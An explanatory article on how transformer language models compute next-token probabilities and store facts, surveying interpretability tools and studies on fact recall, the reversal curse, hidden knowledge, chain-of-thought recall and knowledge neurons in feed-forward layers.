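# How large language models store knowledge and choose the next token

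## How a language model turns a prompt into a token

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes some text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A short procedure then picks one piece, and the program repeats the computation with that piece added. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The computation depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts the next piece well across a huge body of text. After training, the weights stay the same for every prompt. So when a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without a document or search result to draw on, whatever connects France with Paris must be in the weights.

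Most current models are decoder-only transformers. The transformer is a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, and "decoder-only" means that each position in the text can draw only on itself and the positions before it. Researchers can inspect every arithmetic step in such a network, but explaining how those steps produce its behaviour is much harder. A research field called mechanistic interpretability studies this problem.

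### One pass through the network

The prompt is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. This list usually has tens of thousands to around a hundred thousand entries (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Common words tend to have their own entry, so the example prompt becomes five tokens: "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is". The embedding, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns each token in the prompt into a vector of $d$ numbers, where the width $d$ ranges from about a thousand to about ten thousand. The vector for "France" starts out the same in every prompt that contains the word, apart from information about position, which different designs supply in different ways.

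From here on the model keeps one vector for each token position and adds to it layer by layer. That running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

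leaving out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector along the way. Both parts of a layer only ever add to the stream. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus the sum of everything that the attention modules and feed-forward layers contributed, and a good deal of interpretability research depends on this: one can take the sum apart and ask what each term did.

Attention moves information between positions. Without it the vector at "is" could never contain anything about France, because a feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. An attention module consists of several heads in parallel, each with four matrices of its own. At position $t$ a head computes a query $q_t = W_Q h_t$. At each position $s$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key $k_s = W_K h_s$ and a value $v_s = W_V h_s$. How well the query matches each key sets the attention weights, and the weights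 set what the head adds to the stream:

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}, \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s .$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The attention weights are positive and sum to one. If a head at "is" places 0.9 of its weight on "France", the information it copies to the last position is mostly what $W_V$ extracts from the vector for "France".

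The feed-forward layer then transforms the vector at each position:

$$\Delta h = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 .$$

$W_1$ expands the vector, typically to four times its width. Then $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function, which in the original transformer was the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Finally, $W_2$ brings the result back to width $d$. Each number in the expanded vector is a neuron. A neuron's row in $W_1$ determines which vectors activate it, and its column in $W_2$ is what it adds to the stream when active.

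After the last layer only the vector at the final position, above "is", matters for the next token. The unembedding matrix holds one vector $u_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the inner product of $u_v$ with the final vector $h$ gives that token's raw score, its logit $z_v = h \cdot u_v$. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}} .$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 8 for "Paris", 6 for "a" and 5 for "the". Their exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 148, which gives probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Adding ten to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is always about 7.4 times as probable.

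The network outputs probabilities, and a decoding rule outside the network uses them to pick the token. The rule may take the most probable token or draw one at random, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened the probabilities and a truncation step has removed the least likely tokens. If it picks "Paris", the program appends that token and runs the network again on the resulting six tokens, repeating the process until the rule picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. Training uses these same probabilities, repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text.

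### Where the parameters are

The shapes of these matrices determine how many parameters each part of a layer holds. In the standard design, the heads of one attention module together span the full width $d$, so their query matrices hold $d^2$ parameters in total, as do their key, value and output matrices, which makes $4d^2$ for attention. A feed-forward layer whose inner width is $4d$ has two matrices of $4d^2$ parameters each, or $8d^2$ in total. With $d = 4{,}096$ and 32 layers, that makes $12 \times 4{,}096^2 \times 32$, or about 6.4 billion parameters, with 4.3 billion in the feed-forward layers and 2.1 billion in attention. The embedding and unembedding add roughly 0.4 billion each for a vocabulary of 100,000. For OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, which had 96 layers of width 12,288, the same formula gives 174 billion parameters, close to the official size of 175 billion.

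The feed-forward layers contain two thirds of the model's weights, which is one reason to look for facts there. It is a weak reason, because a parameter count measures the layers' capacity without identifying what they store.

Later designs changed these shares. Many models now use a gated feed-forward layer, in which a third matrix computes multipliers for the neurons, and many let several heads share keys and values, which reduces the size of attention. Meta's Llama 3 does both. Its 8-billion-parameter version has the same width and depth as the worked example, but each layer has about $2.5d^2$ parameters in attention and $10.5d^2$ in the feed-forward part, so the feed-forward share rises to four fifths.

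Mixture-of-experts models replace a single feed-forward layer with many alternative ones, called experts, and a small router network selects a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all its weights, while its active parameters are the ones it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. The total affects how much the model could store, and the active count affects how much computation each token requires, so a comparison of model sizes is of little use unless it specifies which count it uses.

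### Features and superposition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers work with features instead. An activation is any vector or number that the network computes from a particular prompt, and a feature is a direction in activation space that stands for a recognisable property, such as "this text is in French". The inner product of the activation with the direction measures how strongly the property is present, and adding more of the direction should strengthen it. Barez and colleagues accept something as a feature only if it predicts the concept and changing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They treat the view that activations are sums of such directions as a useful approximation, since some representations are nonlinear or spread over several interacting subspaces.

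A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a model plausibly needs far more features than that. Superposition means fitting in more than $d$ features by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, along $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Any two of these directions have an inner product of $-0.5$. Each feature is read by taking the inner product of its direction with the activation. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is $(2, 0)$ and the readings are 2, $-1$ and $-1$. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the recovery is exact. If the first two are both active at strength 2, the readings are 1, 1 and $-2$, so the ReLU recovers the right features but at half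 their strength. If all three are active at strength 2, the vectors cancel to $(0, 0)$, and no method can distinguish this from a state in which no feature is active.

Crowding does little harm when the features that share space rarely occur together, and few passages concern France, tax law and beetles at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons responding to several things can arise without it. Superposition is also one possible explanation for why prediction error falls as models get wider.

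### How researchers look inside

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. One could collect the activation vectors at the names of a hundred countries, train a probe to predict the continent, and test it on countries left out of the training. If it succeeds, the vectors contain the continent in a form that a small classifier can extract. Careful researchers also train a control probe on random labels to check that the classifier isn't powerful enough to fit any labels it is given.

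The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Applying it at every layer above "is" shows roughly at which layer "Paris" becomes the highest-scoring token. The result can be misleading because middle layers may not use the same coordinates as the last one. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for it by using the average effect of an activation on later output.

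Other tools change activations while the model runs. In ablation, researchers remove an activation, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. In activation patching, they replace it with the corresponding activation from another run. For example, they might run "The capital of Italy is", save the vector at "Italy" after layer 10, and substitute it for the vector at "France" while the model runs "The capital of France is". If the logit of "Rome" then exceeds that of "Paris", the substituted vector carried information that the model used to choose its answer. Repeating the swap at every layer and position shows where this information affects the answer.

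Attribution graphs are an attempt to map the route from prompt to answer in terms of features. They are built using transcoders, which are substitutes for feed-forward layers. Researchers train a transcoder to produce the same output as the original layer from the same input, but through a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a version with 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the output of all later ones. For a given prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns fixed, added error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and computed how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the logits. They then pruned the graph so that a person could read it.

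However, the graph describes the substitute model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. Barez and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, with all feed-forward layers replaced and no error terms, the top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out, the way GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and recovered only part of it. According to Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, several features promoted large numbers, but unlike the neurons in the earlier analysis, some of them did so almost regardless of the starting year. Lindsey and colleagues themselves got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat a graph as a hypothesis and test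 it by suppressing features in the original model.

Researchers need to intervene on an activation because reading information from it doesn't show that the model uses that information. A probe is a classifier separate from the network, so it can be just as accurate when no later layer uses the information it detects. An intervention changes the activation and lets the later layers run on the changed version. If the answer changes, that is evidence that those layers depend on the activation.

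Information that a probe can read from a model's activations doesn't always determine the model's output. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9 per cent of the trials in which the model had just given a wrong one. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model from 2024. They broke the activations into features and ranked these twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, while removing equally large sets that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random sets flipped 1 per cent. The comparison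 is slightly circular, because the first group was chosen partly for its estimated effect on the output. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, using 28 features, the gap was much smaller, at 12 per cent for features high on both lists and 8.5 per cent for those that mattered only to the probe.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, patching some middle-layer activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. Shi and colleagues show how a linear probe can miss information. When two rare features lie in opposite directions along one axis, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear decoder never explains more than half of the variation in either. An intervention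 that doesn't change the answer is also inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information in two places, and removing one copy then leaves the answer intact.

Researchers have used these tools to try to find out where the weights store a fact, such as the capital of France, and whether they store it in any one place. They have also traced how five ordinary words retrieve that fact rather than another, and how the model weighs the result against every other possible continuation to produce a single token. It is also unclear what size adds, since a larger model performs the same operations as a smaller one, only with more numbers.

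## What it means for a model to store a fact

The rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Saying that a model knows this can mean four different things, and a model can pass the test for one while failing the others.

Saying that a model stores a fact can mean that it completes a sentence as it appeared in the training text. Given an encyclopedia paragraph about Oasis that breaks off just before the name of the club where they first played, the model continues with "the Boardwalk". It can also mean that the model answers any fair question about the fact, whether someone asks where Oasis first played or which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. A third meaning is that the model works out the answer from other facts. The weights might not link the band to the club, but might link Oasis to Manchester, and Manchester in the 1990s to a club where new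 bands played. Finally, it can mean that a probe trained on the model's activations picks the Boardwalk from a list of venues, even though the model itself always names another club.

A model can answer a question wrongly because its weights don't contain the fact, or because they contain it but the question fails to call it up. An ordinary quiz doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to correct the error. If the fact is missing, the model needs more training data or more parameters. If the fact is stored but not recalled, more data of the same sort may not help.

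### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two cases using only the text that models produce. They put each question to a model eight times, drawing answers at random from its probabilities, and had another language model grade them. With $c_q$ correct and $i_q$ incorrect answers to question $q$, the grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

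which leaves out answers that are only partly right or can't be judged. Three correct answers, one incorrect and four of neither sort give a grade of 0.75. For a fact $f$, the definitions are

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f \text{ with } g(q) > 0.5, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all } q \in Q_f .$$

$E_f$ contains two tasks that give the model the original passage up to the missing name. In one, the model has to continue the text, and in the other, it has to answer a question at the end of the passage. It only has to pass one of the two. $Q_f$ contains four questions without the passage, two in the direction of the original sentence (where did Oasis first play?) and two in the reverse direction (who first played at the Boardwalk?), and the model has to pass all four. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model may write before its answer. A model could use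 it to derive a fact it had never stored, so the researchers measured encoding without one. They measured knowing both with and without one.

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts, wrote the questions, and used web search to discard questions with more than one right answer. Reverse questions needed particular care to have only one right answer. For example, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a reverse question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also has to name its director. The team tested 13 models, all released in 2025, and graded more than four million answers. The table gives the results for four of them, as percentages of all facts.

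| Model | Encoded | Known without a chain of thought | Encoded, known only with one | Encoded, not known even with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 could reproduce almost every fact in its original setting, but without a chain of thought they failed to recall about 26 and 34 per cent of the facts. The paper's introduction gives this range as 25 to 33 per cent. When models trained to write a chain of thought did so, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, and at most about 20 per cent of the facts they didn't encode.

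Part of this gap comes from the definitions. If a model got each question right for 90 per cent of facts, with every success independent of the others, it would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 99 per cent of facts but all four questions for only 66 per cent, even though no question is harder than another. Real successes aren't independent, so the distortion is smaller, but not zero. A better comparison uses only the two direct questions, which have the same answer as the encoding tasks. GPT-5 still failed on 17 per cent of the facts it encoded, so the recall problem is real, even if the headline numbers exaggerate it somewhat.

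Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to capacity, meaning how many facts a given number of parameters can hold. That no longer explains most of the errors the strongest models make on facts of this sort.

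### Facts learned in one direction

The direction of the question also matters. GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts that it encoded, and the reverse questions for 74 per cent. This difference is a much milder form of the reversal curse that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated in *The Reversal Curse*.

Researchers invented people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*, and gave GPT-3 further training on sentences about them. Some facts always appeared with the name first and others with the description first, each in 30 wordings. After training on description-first sentences, GPT-3 supplied the right name for 96.7 per cent of new prompts containing the description. For facts it had seen only with the name first, it supplied the right name for 0.0 per cent. In those cases, it gave the correct name no higher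 probability than a random name from the same set. Adding more wordings in the same order or enlarging the training set didn't help. Yet a model that has "A is B" in its prompt can easily conclude that B is A, so the failure lies in what training put into the weights.

The same team found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79 per cent of the time. When given the parents it had named, it identified the child 33 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, and the company may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. But Meta's Llama 1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

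Next-token training may explain the reversal curse. Training on a sentence that gives the name first adjusts the weights to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero, and a different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text in both word orders, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. GPT-5's nine-point gap is much smaller than GPT-3's, probably because many real facts appear on the web in both orders, whereas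 Berglund and colleagues controlled the order.

Calderon and colleagues go further and argue that current models do hold the association in both directions. Their evidence is that in multiple-choice versions of the same questions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and were easier for nine of the 13 models. This doesn't establish their claim, because a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk lists "Oasis" as one of the options. The network can then use a link that runs only from Oasis to the Boardwalk, and match the result against the question. The experiment shows that the model holds enough to recognise the answer, but a one-way link would allow that too.

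### Sentences a model can recite but not use

A stored fact stays tied to the word order of its training text, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a more general dependence on that text. When a model trained on the web answers a question about a person, nobody can tell whether it learned the answer from a biography or from the same question in its training data. They therefore invented 100,000 people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

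When the training data contained one biography per person, with the six facts always in the same order, the models memorised the text but answered almost none of the questions about the second half. Larger models, longer training and other fine-tuning settings made no difference. Accuracy rose greatly when each biography appeared in several wordings, had its sentences shuffled, or used the person's full name instead of "she".

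Probes showed that in models trained on varied text, the vector at the person's name contained the birth city and the other attributes almost completely. In models trained on a single text, this information was spread over the other words of the biography. A question such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" includes the name but not those words. A plausible explanation is that a fixed text lets training tie the city to everything before it, including the date and phrasing. Shuffling makes those cues unreliable and leaves only the name as a consistent cue.

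A model can sometimes still answer questions about a fact it has seen in only one wording, though. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about the first half of the people into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, the models correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the second half, even with one biography per person. Giving some people many biographies also improved the answers about people who had only one. Training on questions or extra biographies about some people seems to affect how the model stores facts about others.

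Allen-Zhu and Li used small models and very regular texts, but their result fits what Calderon and colleagues found in far larger models. A rare fact has presumably appeared in fewer wordings than a famous one, so one would expect models to reproduce it in context but often miss it when asked without that context. However, page views are only a rough proxy for the number of wordings, and nobody outside the companies that train the models can count the wordings in the training data. The two studies also differ in that Allen-Zhu and Li varied the training text, whereas Calderon and colleagues rephrased the questions and found no significant effect.

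### Answers a model can rank but does not give

A fact might also be present in a model's activations without ever appearing in its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They take a set of right and wrong answers to a question, let some scoring method $S$ score each one, and measure knowledge as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

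$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big],$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model outputs. It can be the probability of the answer itself, or the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks the model whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the activations that the model computes from the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score yields a higher $K$ than every external one.

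The study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all older than the ones in WikiProfile. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one by hand if it hadn't come up. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, because BMW has an engine called B58. It gave "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset, nearly zero. The question had two right answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The answer probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, the true-or-false prompt in five, and the probe in all eight.

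Across the models, the probe's $K$ was on average 40 per cent higher than the best external score's. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama 3. For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2 per cent under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1 per cent.

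These results don't settle whether the model itself knows the answers. The probe is given a candidate answer before it scores it, so it measures recognition, much as a multiple-choice question does. The model may also make little use of the information the probe reads, as Tiwari and colleagues found with truth probes. Anyone can get some of this information without a probe, since the true-or-false prompt did better than the answer probabilities in every setting. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may just be encoded facts that the model would recall in a different context. That is plausible, but the two teams tested different models on different facts.

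The practical obstacle is getting the model to produce the right answer at all. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Adding the right answer to the samples by hand raised the method's accuracy to 32.0 per cent.

### Why a chain of thought helps with a simple question

A chain of thought helps models with long calculations, and it also helps them answer factual questions that have no steps to work through, such as where Oasis first played. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, measured this effect on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 45.2 per cent of the questions correctly without a chain of thought and 60.1 per cent with one. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised this to 70.0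 per cent, with only slightly longer chains. The training also improved results on questions from other sources, though by much less.

Models trained to write a chain of thought gave the right answer in a larger share of eight attempts when they wrote one. Calderon and colleagues therefore ruled out more varied answers, which would make a right one more likely to turn up among several attempts, as the main cause of the improvement in these models. In the smaller Gemma 3 models, which wrote a chain of thought only because the prompt asked for it, the chance of at least one right answer rose but the share of right answers fell.

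Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why a chain of thought helps models answer factual questions. They used models whose chain of thought can be switched on and off, two sets of 1,000 questions, and up to 100 sampled answers per question. Switching on the chain of thought raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples, in some cases to nearly double. Questions labelled as needing several steps gained no more than simple ones, although few questions had that label. The gain therefore seems to come from better recall, which the researchers traced to two causes in separate experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

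The first cause is extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's own chain of thought with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer from there. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without any chain of thought to 26.2 per cent. On EntityQuestions, which asks about facts such as spouses and record labels, it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. To check whether the model simply performs better in the mode in which it had more training, they also tried the phrase just once in the same mode, and the long version did better. The filler is fixed in advance, so its words can't carry an intermediate result. The extra computation must happen in the activations at those positions, which later positions can access through attention. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens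 of filler and then declined, and it never matched that of a real chain of thought.

The second cause, which the paper calls factual priming, is the content of the chain. The researchers extracted the facts from each chain, removed those that repeated the question or stated the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list with chain of thought switched off. The lists recovered most of the gain, while meaningless text of similar length did considerably worse. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash at first gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly answered Birendra when the prompt listed the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when the prompt contained filler of the same length. The filter removed the answer only from statements that tied it to the question, so the correct name could still appear in some lists, and copying it may account for part of the measured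 effect.

Priming is risky because the model may invent the facts it writes down. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts by web search. On SimpleQA Verified, chains with only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4 per cent of the time, compared with 26.4 per cent for chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question. This doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because the same failure of recall might produce both. Inserting a false fact into an otherwise sound chain would test this more directly.

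### What the behavioural test leaves open

The definition of encoding assumes that the original passage prompts the model to recall the fact without giving it away. The WikiProfile passages are about 100 words long, and a paragraph about a young band in Manchester narrows the possible venues considerably. A model that knows the city's clubs well might complete it correctly without having stored where the band played. The researchers' pipeline rejected answers it classified as guessable, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so the passages don't make the answers obvious to every model. But stronger models have more background knowledge to guess from, and the claim that encoding is nearly complete applies to the strongest models. A useful control would be to test models on passages about events after their training data ends, where every correct completion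 must be an inference or a guess.

The test may also miss facts that a model has stored. With a chain of thought, models produced some facts that they had failed to complete in context. Calderon and colleagues attribute these successes to inference or guessing, but acknowledge that the two encoding tasks may have missed some stored facts.

The figure of 95 to 98 per cent also depends on the choice of facts. Developers have good reason to include Wikipedia in the training data, often with particular care, and the researchers looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded. Gemini 2.5 Flash encoded 91 per cent of the WikiProfile facts and knew 45 per cent without a chain of thought, where knowing a fact meant answering four questions about it correctly. On SimpleQA Verified, which asks one question per fact, it answered about 21 per cent correctly. The model may or may not have encoded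 the facts it missed there, and the Wikipedia figure may not carry over to company records, local history or specialist literature.

Finally, a correct answer doesn't show where the model stores the fact. Two models could give the same responses to every question about Oasis while one relied on a few neurons in a single layer and the other on small contributions from weights throughout the network. Researchers can tell the two apart only by experimenting on their weights and activations.

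## Facts held in the feed-forward layers

The best-known account of fact storage puts facts in the feed-forward layers and treats each neuron as one entry in a memory. It starts by rewriting the layer's formula as a sum over neurons. If $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s row in $W_1$ and $v_i$ is its column in $W_2$, the layer adds

$$\Delta h = \sum_i m_i v_i + b_2, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot h + b_{1,i})$$

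to the residual stream. The row $k_i$ is the neuron's key and the column $v_i$ is its value. The better the incoming vector $h$ matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds. Attention has keys and values too, but it computes them afresh for every prompt, while these are fixed weights.

### A neuron for Michael Jordan

Suppose a tiny model has five directions in its residual stream, which stand for "Michael", "Jordan", "Phelps", basketball and swimming, in that order. The prompt is "Michael Jordan plays". An earlier attention head has copied the first name to the position of the surname, so the vector there is $h = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)$. The layer has two neurons, each with a ReLU and a bias of $-1$:

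$$k_1 = (1,1,0,0,0),\; v_1 = (0,0,0,3,0); \qquad k_2 = (1,0,1,0,0),\; v_2 = (0,0,0,0,3).$$

The first neuron's activation is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and the second's is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, so the layer adds 3 units of basketball and no swimming. For "Michael Phelps" it is the other way round. Without the bias of $-1$, the shared first name would give the Phelps neuron an activation of 1 for Michael Jordan, and the layer would add some swimming as well.

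The feed-forward layer adds information about basketball at the position of "Jordan", but the model predicts the next token from the position of "plays", so a later attention head has to copy the information there. If the copied information raises the logit of "basketball" by 3, that token becomes about 20 times as probable relative to any token whose logit stays the same.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) uses a similar example to distinguish two operations. Matching the key combines two names into one person, and adding the value retrieves something the prompt doesn't contain. But Beckmann also points out that both descriptions fit any matrix multiplication. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), any linear layer trained by gradient descent can even be written as a key–value memory of its training examples. The key–value formula is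 therefore true of every feed-forward layer, including one with random weights. It is informative about facts only if the keys of trained neurons match recognisable inputs and their values promote fitting outputs.

### What trained neurons match and promote

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and searched the training text for the passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in each neuron's top 25 passages and found at least one for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the first nine layers, the patterns were mostly in wording. For example, one neuron in the first layer was most active when a passage ended in "substitutes". In the higher layers, the patterns were more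 often in meaning, such as passages about television shows or time ranges.

To see which tokens the values promote, the researchers multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with the residual stream, and checked whether the highest-scoring token was the word that followed the neuron's top passage. In the first ten layers it almost never was. From layer 11 on, the rate of agreement rose to 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. A random token is a weak baseline, since "the" alone makes up around one word in twenty of English text. Agreement in the lower layers may be low only because those layers use different coordinates from the last one.

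In the same experiments, a layer's prediction usually seemed to come from many neurons combined rather than from a single one. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the token a layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons.

A second study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), looked at the values more closely in the same Wikipedia model and in OpenAI's GPT-2. Annotators read the 30 tokens that each sampled value promoted most. One value in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The annotators could assign 37 per cent of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55 and 23 per cent.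 Increasing the weight of just ten values made GPT-2's output almost 50 per cent less toxic.

Researchers still study single neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they are almost as interpretable as the features extracted by training a separate network on a model's activations. But a value that promotes words for drinks isn't a fact, and neither of the two early studies tested whether a neuron connects a particular subject with a particular attribute.

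### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, did test this. They used BERT, a 12-layer Google model from 2018 that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, and 27,738 facts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each prompt they gave every neuron a score based on how the probability $P$ of the right answer changes as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value $\bar w$:

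$$\bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0).$$

The right-hand side shows that the score is the drop in probability that silencing the neuron would cause. The researchers kept neurons with at least a fifth of the highest score. Of these, they kept only the neurons that recurred across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, to exclude neurons that respond to wording.

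This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of them on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Doing either to the most active neurons changed it by less than 2 per cent. In a small editing test, the researchers subtracted the vector for the old answer from the values of a fact's neurons and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4 per cent of cases, and in none when they altered random neurons.

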